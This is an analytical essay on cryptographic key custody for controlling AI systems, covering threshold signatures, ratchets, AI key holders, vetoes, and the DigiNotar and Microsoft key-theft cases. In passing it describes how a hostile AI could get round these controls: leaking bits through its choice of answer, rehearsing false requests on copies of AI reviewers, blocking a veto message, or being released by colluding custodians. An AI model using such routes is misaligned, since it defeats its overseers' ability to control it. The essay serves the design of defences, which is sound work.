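Being persuasive doesn't help an AI against such a checker. Suppose the warehouse controller raises the speed limit whenever the AI proves that the vehicle can stop before it reaches a person. The specification uses the earlier braking figure of 3 metres per second each second. Ignoring reaction time, a vehicle travelling at v metres per second can stop within d metres if

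v² / (2 × 3) ≤ d

If the sensors detect people at 5 metres, the checker accepts 19 km/h, which takes 4.6 metres to stop, and rejects 40 km/h.

But an engineer put the braking figure of 3 m/s² into the specification. If the floor is wet and the vehicle brakes at only 1.5 m/s², it needs 9.3 metres to stop from 19 km/h. It will hit a person 5 metres ahead at about 13 km/h, and the proof will still be valid. An engineer who took a bribe or believed false brake tests could cause this collision, just as the safety officer could.

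In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose a more general version. A named authority publishes a test φ(x, y), where x stands for signed inputs and y for the AI's output. The AI supplies a proof that φ(x, y) = 1, and independent software checks it. Before acting on the output, the responsible person or organisation commits the proof and the details of the decision to a ledger that allows additions but no changes, so auditors can examine them later. Avni and colleagues demonstrate the method on tax calculations, vehicle rules and recommendation systems. They treat the authenticity of the inputs and the correctness of the specification as separate problems, and both depend on people.

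The box in Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* needs a much more ambitious test, because its arbiter has to recognise a friendly AI. One commenter on the post pointed out that the arbiter may reject some safe AIs but must never accept an unsafe one, since a superhuman AI will search for a case the arbiter gets wrong. Another doubted that any proof technique would work on a finished AI supplied by a hostile AI.

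Christiano also suggested using the box for easier problems, such as finding a short program that predicts some physical data. The box is safest when only one answer can pass the test, because the AI then has no choice about what people read. If 256 answers would pass, the AI could send readers up to 8 bits of information through its choice of answer.

Somebody still has to write the specification and install the checker. If people can update the specification, they need a signing key, so the scheme has key holders again. If nobody can update it, any mistakes in it are permanent, just as they are in a rule whose key is gone. Automatic release still helps the key holders, because they approve one general test, with months to examine it, instead of judging each release while the AI argues for it.

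### Rules that change in only one direction

A ratchet is a rule about future rules that lets them change in only one direction. Suppose the warehouse controller accepts a new limit only if it is no higher than the old one. The limit is 10 km/h, and the officers sign "limit 8 km/h, version 8" because the brakes are worn. After its usual checks, the controller confirms that 8 is no more than 10 and loads the rule. An attacker then wins over all seven officers, who sign "limit 60 km/h, version 9". The signatures are valid, but the controller refuses the file because 60 is more than 8.

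However, once the officers lower the limit to 8 km/h, nobody can restore it to 10, even after mechanics replace the brakes. Corrupt officers could also sign "limit 0 km/h" and disable the vehicle permanently. A temporary rule would reduce this risk. If the 8 km/h limit expired after 30 days, the vehicle would return to 10 without anyone signing a looser rule.

Aarne and Petrie discuss a ratchet in the opposite direction, meant to protect chip owners from abusive rule-makers by letting rules become only more permissive. The simplest way to build it is to make updates voluntary, since owners would install only the ones that gave them more options. For example, after a major AI incident, new chips might start with a ban on nearly all large computations, and approvers could add exceptions as they learned what was safe. They acknowledge that this often wouldn't be reasonable, because nobody could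 add restrictions in response to new evidence of danger or force owners to fix flaws in the original firmware. It also wouldn't stop corrupt key holders from approving a dangerous exception, which would then be permanent.

A designer can avoid both extremes by fixing a lower and an upper bound and letting the key holders choose any value between them. The table shows how each kind of controller would treat a validly signed change from 10 km/h, with bounds of 3 and 20 km/h.

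| New limit | Tighten only | Loosen only | Fixed bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km/h | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| 8 km/h | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| 15 km/h | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| 60 km/h | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |

For AI chips, a "baseline ruleset" could provide the lower bound. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) defines this as a simple, fairly restrictive set of rules that a chip returns to when its licence or full ruleset expires. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a minimal version that slows the chip but nobody can revoke. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights, because chips would always allow sufficiently small computations, whatever the approvers signed or refused to sign.

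A baseline would also make the one-signature extensions less necessary, since an expired ruleset would no longer shut chips down completely. Without those extensions, bloc A couldn't secretly keep an old ruleset in force. But Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very hard to build into early chips. They also doubt that major states would accept being indefinitely unable to do frontier AI research.

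It is easy to tell whether one speed limit is stricter than another, but hard to compare almost any other kind of rule. Suppose the officers want to replace "10 km/h everywhere" with "8 km/h near people, 12 km/h elsewhere". The new rule is stricter near people but looser elsewhere, so a tighten-only controller must refuse it. A new rule is stricter only if the old rule permits everything that the new one does. No general method can check this for rules written as arbitrary programs, and Aarne and Petrie's rules arrive as firmware. Checking should be more practical in the Governable AI design, because Wang and colleagues restrict their rules to simple logical forms. Software could analyse these and search for any command that the new rule permits and the old one forbids.

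A stricter rule isn't always safer. A rule that keeps a vehicle's steering locked straight ahead permits fewer commands than one that allows turns, but it stops the vehicle from swerving to avoid someone.

### AI systems as key holders

AI key holders would have no families to threaten, and they could review a proposed rule in seconds, fast enough for the ten-minute updates that Dalrymple suggested. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a similar system for cloud computing, where AI agents change the settings of servers and databases. Several other AI systems review each proposed change, and each signs its vote with its own key. A gate checks the votes before making the change. In tests on invented scenarios, unsafe approvals fell from 18.5% with a single AI reviewer to 0.3% with a panel, and the panel added a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds. However, these safety figures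 exclude ambiguous scenarios, where a key holder's judgement matters most.

Seven copies of one model are not independent holders, because text that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. An attacker who obtains another copy can also test thousands of false requests on it in private, then send the real holders only the one that worked. The attacker can't copy a human officer to practice on, and the officer might report the first failed attempt.

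He and Yu measure how far two reviewers fail on the same requests with a correlation coefficient, ρ. If each reviewer fails on a fraction p of requests, both fail on a fraction

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

For reviewers that each fail on 10% of requests, the results are:

| Correlation between failures (ρ) | Requests on which both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% |

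Unless tests provide better evidence, He and Yu treat models from the same family as highly correlated, with ρ as high as 1. Models from different families can still fail together, as can AI advisers from different developers.

Choosing a different developer is therefore only a start. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) treats two sources that vouch for a fact as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no shared source of data. In its tests, two compromised sources that shared a domain defeated an ordinary two-source rule 67% of the time, but never succeeded when the monitor took the shared domain into account. By the same standard, two AI holders would not be independent if one company ran both on its servers, or if both relied on the same summary of a rule.

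Auditors could give two models the same difficult requests and count how often both fail on the same one. If the models never failed together in 3,000 cases, the auditors could be about 95% confident that joint failures occur less than once in 1,000 similar requests. But a hostile AI would look for requests unlike the ones in the test. In the discussion of *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, one commenter suggested combining two checkers that each had a 50% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, so that an AI would have only a 25% chance of fooling both. Another replied that they couldn't see how anyone could be confident that the two chances were independent.

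People would still choose the models, write their instructions and run the computers that store their keys. In He and Yu's system, central software selects the reviewers and sets the conditions for approval, so a corrupt administrator of that software might not need to mislead any of the models. A more cautious scheme would require one AI signature in addition to five human ones. A faulty AI could then block a good rule, but it couldn't make a bad one easier to approve.

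### How much damage corrupt holders can do

These options differ most in what happens after an attacker has won over t holders, which is the case that threshold schemes don't cover.

| Option | Worst that t corrupt holders can do | Who else has power |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signing key | Sign any rule, including 60 km/h | The manufacturer |
| Destroyed key | Nothing, unless they were corrupt before its destruction | Authors of the last rule; anyone who can replace the controller |
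| Automatic release | Sign a specification that lets anything pass, if updates are possible | Authors of the specification; people who supply the inputs |
| Tighten-only ratchet | Stop the vehicle permanently | Whoever sets the starting rule |
| Fixed bounds | Set any limit from 3 to 20 km/h | Whoever sets the bounds |
| AI systems as holders | Sign any rule, as with an ordinary key | People who choose, instruct and host the models |

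Limiting what a key permits can achieve more than adding holders. In the earlier example of five holders with a common cause, moving from a 3-of-5 to a 5-of-9 scheme reduced the chance of failure by only about 12%. If the scheme stays at 3-of-5 and the controller can never exceed 20 km/h, corrupt holders are as likely as before to misuse the key, but the vehicle hits people at 20 km/h instead of 60. Collision energy grows with the square of the speed, so it falls by 89%. Injuries don't follow energy exactly, but the difference is large enough that the comparison should hold. The cap also protects against honest mistakes, and it works even if one argument persuades every holder.

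Designers can narrow other keys too. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that work only near approved servers. The owner of those servers could decide where people use the chips, but couldn't single out one customer's chip among others in the same building. For an encrypted AI, the operators could use a new key for each session and destroy the keys to rejected answers immediately, so that holders who later became corrupt couldn't read those answers. But these methods can't limit the damage from a key that decrypts the AI itself, because using it once can release a complete copy.

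## Does a custody failure turn prevention back into detection?

Capping what a key permits limits the harm that corrupt holders can do, but nothing prevents them from abusing the key within the cap. If the warehouse controller accepts any limit up to 20 km/h, officers who have taken a bribe can sign a limit of 20 km/h, and preventing harm then depends on somebody noticing in time. This weakens the main appeal of these schemes, which was that nobody would have to catch a hostile AI misbehaving.

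### The guarantee and its condition

If the verifier works as designed, a t-of-n scheme guarantees that no violation occurs unless an attacker breaks the cryptography or compromises at least t holders in one epoch.

Let C be the probability that somebody breaks the cryptography in a given year, and H the probability that an attacker compromises t holders within one epoch that year. The probability of a violation that year is at most C + H. If C is one in a trillion and H is one in a hundred, the sum is about one in a hundred.

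The verifier can't check whether t holders are compromised, so evidence about H has to come from people: auditors, colleagues who report a bribe, and investigators who compare the record of key use with what the holders remember approving. The length of the epoch matters too. If nobody refreshes or rotates anything, the epoch is the whole life of the key.

A conditional guarantee can still be a guarantee of prevention. A locked door keeps out everyone without a key, whether or not anyone watches the people who have one. Watching the key holders gives others a reason to believe the condition is met and shortens any period when it isn't.

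### Three views of what is left

Prevention seems to turn back into detection when an attacker can reach t holders, but not otherwise. Designers turned to cryptography because they doubted that people could spot and stop a hostile AI in time, and Wang and colleagues reject human oversight partly because such an AI could subvert it. A scheme that relies on people to spot a corrupted holder in time has the same weakness, except that the AI must fool different people. The scheme still stops a thief with t − 1 shares, or an AI with no route to the holders, even if nobody ever learns of the attempt.

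On a more hopeful view, people must still monitor the officers' signatures, but there are far fewer of these than of the AI's commands. Suppose the warehouse AI issues ten commands a second, or 864,000 a day, while seven officers each sign at most four rules a year, or 28 signatures in total. If a monitor wrongly flags one event in 1,000, the commands produce 864 false alarms a day and the signatures produce about one every 36 years. Auditors could investigate every signature in person.

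That advantage depends on keys being used rarely. Petrie's off-switch could need two billion licences a day, which would be harder to review than the warehouse commands. The signing log also wouldn't show the bribe, threat or months of friendly advice that came before a compromised signature. To look for those, somebody would have to watch the key holders' private lives.

Others would argue that prevention and detection cover each other's failures. The threshold forces an attacker to go through several people, which takes time and creates witnesses, and watchers can use that time to revoke a key or replace a holder. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope for similar safeguards that "deny, delay, and expose" an AI's malicious actions. This works only if the attack is discovered before it does harm and the two protections fail independently, which they don't if one intruder can both use the key and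 delete the records.

Aarne and Petrie expect AI chips to need both prevention and detection. They would want some inspections even when chips enforce a ruleset themselves, because nobody could entirely trust the chips' resistance to tampering. They also expect national intelligence agencies to search for violations.

Aarne and Petrie also point out that prevention can leave honest states worse off when it fails on one side. Suppose bloc A secretly frees its chips from the rules. If the agreement relies only on verification, B and C can abandon it as soon as they find out. If their own chips enforce the rules, B and C stay bound while they look for a way out, and A can refuse to sign the update that would release them. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable. They make an exception for a world in which a brief violation could do catastrophic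 damage or give one side a decisive advantage. With nearly immediate verification, the violator might have only hours to act, and in April 2025 Aarne and Petrie didn't think it plausible that this would be enough time.

### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that signs certificates stating which public key belongs to which website. Browsers worldwide accepted its signatures. Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report of the official investigation, describes key custody that appeared strong. DigiNotar kept its secret keys in hardware security modules, in a room that staff could enter only with a hand scan and a PIN. Two people had to approve each certificate request, and authorised staff activated the keys with smartcards. Once a key was active, though, the software signed requests automatically.

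An intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the part of the network that held the signing servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The servers could obtain signatures from the hardware without involving the people who were supposed to approve them, so the intruder did not need to copy a key or corrupt an employee. Fox-IT eventually identified 531 false certificates and warned that the list was incomplete.

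DigiNotar discovered the problem fairly quickly, on 19 July, when its staff repaired an automatic check that had stopped working and the check turned up certificates missing from the company's records. Over the next eight days staff revoked the false certificates they could find. By the end of the month they believed they had contained the incident, but they had missed a certificate for google.com. In August, attackers used it to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. On 28 August a Gmail user posted a warning that had appeared in Google's Chrome browser, which ran extra checks on Google's own certificates. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day.

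DigiNotar discovered the false certificates nine days after the first one appeared and 32 days after the break-in, but the one for google.com remained valid for another 41 days. *Operation Black Tulip*, a note from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticises the company for not promptly telling its customers or the authorities. Most browser makers withdrew their trust in DigiNotar within about a week of the news becoming public. Early detection could probably have prevented most of the interception if DigiNotar had told them in July.

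DigiNotar also generally stored its logs on the servers that the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering. A suspicious entry could suggest that something had happened, but the lack of one could not prove that nothing had. Nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected systems, and DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

#### Public certificate logs

Browsers later began requiring public records of certificates, under a system called Certificate Transparency. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to several public logs, where entries can be added but not deleted. Each log returns a signed receipt that commits its operator to publishing the certificate soon. A browser that enforces the system rejects any certificate with too few receipts, even if the authority's signature is valid.

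An intruder like DigiNotar's could still obtain a false certificate for google.com, but couldn't use it against such a browser without publicly logging it. Google, or anyone else who monitors the logs, could then raise the alarm, but the false certificate would still work in the meantime. The owner of a small website who never checks the logs may not find out about a false certificate for it. The log operators also become key holders, since a dishonest operator could sign a receipt and never publish the certificate. Browsers reduce this risk by asking for receipts from more than one log.

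The same idea would suit AI chips. In the earlier example, bloc A secretly signed an extension of an old ruleset and installed it in its own data centres. If every chip also required a receipt from a public log, A would have to publish the extension before using it. But it matters who runs the log. If B runs the only one, B can block an extension by refusing a receipt, but if a receipt from any one of ten logs is enough, A needs only one friendly operator.

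### The Microsoft signing key, 2023

In 2023, intruders used a stolen key to access the email of senior US officials. The fullest account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The key signed tokens, small files that a mail server uses to identify the logged-in user. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But staff had to rotate these keys by hand, and after a major outage linked to that process in 2021, Microsoft stopped rotating them. With no rotation and no automatic warning about the keys' age, the key's epoch in effect lasted seven years.

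An espionage group called Storm-0558, which investigators associate with China, used the key to make its own tokens. The key should have opened only consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open business and government mailboxes too. The known misuse began around 15 May 2023, but Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so it may have started earlier.

The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intrusion first. On 15 June, its security staff saw unusual access to the department's email, and the next day an alert rule they had written went off several times. The rule used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. The rule had given false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. The Board dates the invalidation of the key to 24 June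 and Microsoft's discovery that the intruders were forging tokens to 26 June, so the order of events is a little unclear. By the time the key was invalidated, the intruders had entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

| | DigiNotar | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| First known misuse | 10 July 2011 | About 15 May 2023 |
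| Discovery | 19 July, by the company (9 days) | 15 June, by a customer (about 31 days) |
| End of the main misuse | 29 August (50 days) | 24 June (about 40 days) |
| What gave it away | Certificates missing from the company's records | Unusual access to mailboxes |
| How the intruder got in | Through web servers, on 17 June | Unknown |

The times for Microsoft start at the first known misuse, but the theft may have happened much earlier. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the intruders got the key and confirmed none of them. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, then corrected it six months later because it had found no evidence for a central part. It suspects a link to an intrusion by the same group in 2021, but has no specific evidence for one. If that suspicion is right, the intruders had the key for about two years while Microsoft and its customers relied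 on it.

This attack could have been much easier to detect than it was, so it supports the bleak view less than it first seems to. The cryptography did not protect anyone, although it worked perfectly. But an event that should never happen is easy to detect, and the 2016 key was no longer supposed to sign new tokens. An alert for any new token with its signature could have exposed the attack on the first day, but nobody had set one up. After Microsoft invalidated the key, every further attempt to sign with it had to come from the intruders, which helped investigators trace them with high confidence.

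The Board also describes a practice at Google that combines the two kinds of protection. Where possible, Google records each login credential in a database when it issues one, so it can later check whether a credential it receives is one that it issued. With such a system, a thief who had the signing key could make a credential with a valid signature, but the server would refuse it unless the thief had also altered the database. Fox-IT had a similar change made at DigiNotar on 1 September 2011, when the service that tells browsers whether a certificate is still valid began to reject every certificate missing from the company's records.

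In both systems, the machine checks beforehand a record that investigators might otherwise have read after the event. A warehouse controller could do the same by loading a rule only if its signatures are valid and the rule also appears in meeting minutes kept by people who hold no signing keys. The two systems are the best evidence that prevention and detection can cover each other's failures, though this works only as long as one intruder can't reach both the key and the record. The Board also notes that outside services that merely rely on a provider's login system can't check the provider's database.

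### Tracing dishonest holders

Unlike Microsoft's key, some keys are shared among several people. Investigators then also need to know which holder misused the key, and cryptographers have developed three kinds of scheme that help.

An accountable threshold signature shows which t holders signed, as do counted signatures and the signed approvals in Porechna's design. In some accountable schemes, the public can't tell who signed, but someone with a tracing key can. If a thief signs with a stolen key, the evidence points to the key's owner. It also can't distinguish the four officers who took a bribe from the fifth, who believed the false brake tests.

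#### Traceable secret sharing

Traceable secret sharing deals with holders who sell their shares. Suppose someone sells a sealed program that recovers the warehouse key when given one more share. The scheme is still 2-of-3, with the original shares of 1 for Ana, 6 for Ben and 11 for Chloe, all modulo 17. Ben buys the program to find out whose share is inside.

Ben enters his true share, 6, and the program returns the secret, 13. He then enters 7 instead. If the program contains Ana's share, it calculates twice hers minus his, so the answer falls by 1, to 12. If it contains Chloe's share, it calculates three times his minus twice hers, so the answer rises by 3, to 16. Ben can therefore identify the seller without opening the program.

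A careful seller can defeat this simple test by having the program check its answer against the public key and return nothing if the answer is wrong. Ben would also have to persuade a court that he hadn't written the program himself, so a full scheme must produce evidence that neither the tester nor the person who dealt out the shares could fake. The test also works only if the program contains fewer than t shares. If Ana and Chloe have already pooled theirs, the program can return 13 without further input, and Ben's change has no effect.

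#### Secret sharing with snitching

Once holders have pooled their shares, the most promising witness is one of them. It is hard to let that person prove the collusion without also letting colluders frame someone innocent. If Ana and Ben pool their shares, they can work out the whole line, 13 + 5x, including Chloe's share. If publishing Chloe's share counted as proof that she had leaked it, Ana and Ben could frame her.

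*Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (2019), a design in which holders lose a deposit for misconduct, rejects this kind of evidence for that reason. *ETHTID* (2021), a system for revealing secrets at an agreed time, proposes snitching as future work but warns that snitching might tempt members to collude to frame someone.

Secret sharing with snitching is meant to make every unauthorised recovery of the secret produce proof of the collusion. It relies on a calculation that one computer can do, but that computers whose owners distrust one another can't practically do together. Somebody therefore has to run it alone, which gives them evidence against the others. The assumption that joint calculation is impractical could weaken as methods for it improve.

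The person with the evidence also needs a reason to use it. *Earn While You Reveal* (2023) includes a "traitor's contract", which protects the first colluder to report from the penalty the others face, so that person can safely go along with the plan and then expose it. *Economically Viable Randomness* (2020) proposes a reward instead. In a version with nine shares, the holders deposit nine coins in total, and the system may protect at most three coins' worth of value. Anyone who rebuilds the secret early can steal up to three coins or claim nine by informing. Informants can collect through a new account, which makes it hard for their partners to punish them.

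These proportions are hard to apply to AI. If misusing a key were worth $1 billion, the deposits would have to total $3 billion. Holders who act out of fear or conviction aren't comparing sums of money. Punishment can also weaken the scheme. In *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems*, a punished participant's share becomes public, so a 5-of-7 scheme would continue as 4-of-6.

| Scheme | What it reveals | To whom | What it assumes |
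|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable threshold signature | Which keys signed | Anyone who checks, or only someone with a tracing key | No thief has an honest holder's key |
| Traceable secret sharing | Whose shares somebody leaked | Whoever obtains and tests the program that uses them | Somebody obtains the program; in the simple version, it contains fewer than t shares |
| Secret sharing with snitching | Proof that holders pooled their shares | At least one colluder, who can pass it on | The calculation is too heavy to do jointly, and informing pays |

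An accountable signature can help prevent harm if a machine waits before acting on it. Proof that key holders pooled their shares comes later, when at least one colluder may already know the secret, so it mainly deters people from trying.

### Delays and vetoes

A delay gives people time to act on what they discover. Suppose the warehouse has five officers with a threshold of three, and the controller works like this:

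1. Three officers sign "limit 20 km/h, version 9".
2. The controller checks their signatures, publishes the file and starts a seven-day clock. The old limit of 10 km/h stays in force.
3. During the week, any one of a few named people can cancel the new limit by signing a veto.
4. If nobody does, the controller loads the new limit on the eighth day.

Suppose an attacker approaches three officers, and each independently reports the approach with probability r. The probability that none of them reports it is (1 − r)³. If r is 0.5, this is 0.5³ = 0.125, so one attempt in eight would go unreported. If r is 0.2, it rises to 0.8³ = 0.512, or slightly more than half of attempts.

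Without a delay, a report helps only if it arrives before the third signature. An attacker who visits all three officers on the same evening could have the vehicle driving at 20 km/h before any of them phones the police. With the delay, a report the next morning is early enough, even from an officer who signed under threat and waited until their family was safe.

The formula assumes that the officers decide separately, so it can overstate the chance of exposure. If there is a 50% chance that they all work somewhere that ignores reports, so that r is 0, and a 50% chance that r is 0.4, the average is still 0.2, but the probability that the attempt stays secret rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6³ ≈ 0.61. The formula also assumes that the attacker finds three willing officers at the first attempt, which can make exposure look less likely than it is. An attacker who has to approach all five goes unreported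 with a probability of only 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, even if r is 0.2.

Officers who believe a false argument won't report an attack, because they don't know one has happened. For them r is close to zero, and the published file is the better protection. If outside readers have a 70% chance of spotting the danger within the week, a deception that fools three officers still fails 70% of the time.

Seven days may well be too short. DigiNotar took nine days to discover its false certificates, the State Department about a month to notice the intruders, and Sky Mavis six days to learn of the Ronin theft. A public notice, which none of them had, should make discovery much faster, but somebody has to read it, and an attacker can choose a week when that is less likely. *Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets* (2026) discusses this problem in a scheme that releases a person's digital assets after death,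 where witnesses may falsely report the death while the owner is alive but unable to respond.

An attacker could also keep the veto from arriving. If the warehouse AI controls the network, it can discard the veto and wait for the eighth day. It would be safer for the controller to load the new limit only after an independent reviewer signs a clearance message at the end of the week. The AI gains nothing by blocking that message, because the old limit stays in place without it. This adds another key holder, however, whose illness or stubbornness can delay a good rule.

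A wrongful veto only delays the warehouse, but one person could shut down a data centre by vetoing the renewal of a chip licence that is about to expire. A waiting period also holds up urgent changes, so where stricter limits are safer, the controller could load them immediately and delay only looser ones.

### Secret decryption and irreversible harm

These safeguards work because corrupt officers need the controller to accept their rule, so the controller can make them wait. Decryption involves no verifier, so five custodians who hold enough shares to read an encrypted AI's output can combine them privately on a laptop, without submitting anything that could be published, delayed or vetoed.

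According to *Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets*, holders who pool their shares leave no trace, and colluders can arrange and pay for the deal without trusting one another. *Proof of file access in a private P2P network using blockchain* (2019) describes a system in which users who want to open a file must request shares of its key, and the requests leave evidence on a blockchain. But if about two-thirds of the participants exchange their shares outside the system, they can rebuild the key without leaving that evidence. A custody failure may therefore be worse than a return to detection, because prevention has failed and the collusion may also go undetected.

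Slowing the decryption down doesn't solve this. A designer could require a week of computation after the holders combine their shares, but the holders could run it in private, and nobody else would know to stop them.

A better approach is to ensure that t holders can't decrypt alone. In *Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets*, even if the people who keep the shares pool all of them, they obtain only one secret, which doesn't let them read anybody's will. An encrypted AI's operators could similarly encrypt its output twice, with one key split among the custodians and the other kept inside a guarded device. The device would announce each request and wait a week before removing its layer. Corrupt custodians would have to wait too, or break into the device. This restores the delay, but losing the device would make the output unreadable.

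Whatever the design, detection prevents a particular harm only if

time to discover + time to respond < time until the harm is irreversible

A delay allows more time before the harm becomes irreversible, and public logs and alert staff shorten the time to detection. For the State Department's stolen emails, the time before irreversible harm was close to zero, since reading a message can't be undone. Discovery after a month still protected the emails that the intruders hadn't read yet, which was worth a good deal because the theft went on for weeks, one mailbox after another.

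Decrypting an AI and copying it to an outside computer may happen only once. If investigators discover the copy a day later, they can identify the custodians, repair the scheme and perhaps protect the next AI, but it is too late to prevent the release. The prospect of being caught might have deterred the custodians. It would deter a thief who hoped to enjoy the money, but would do much less to deter someone who thought releasing the AI was right, or who expected the AI to protect them afterwards.
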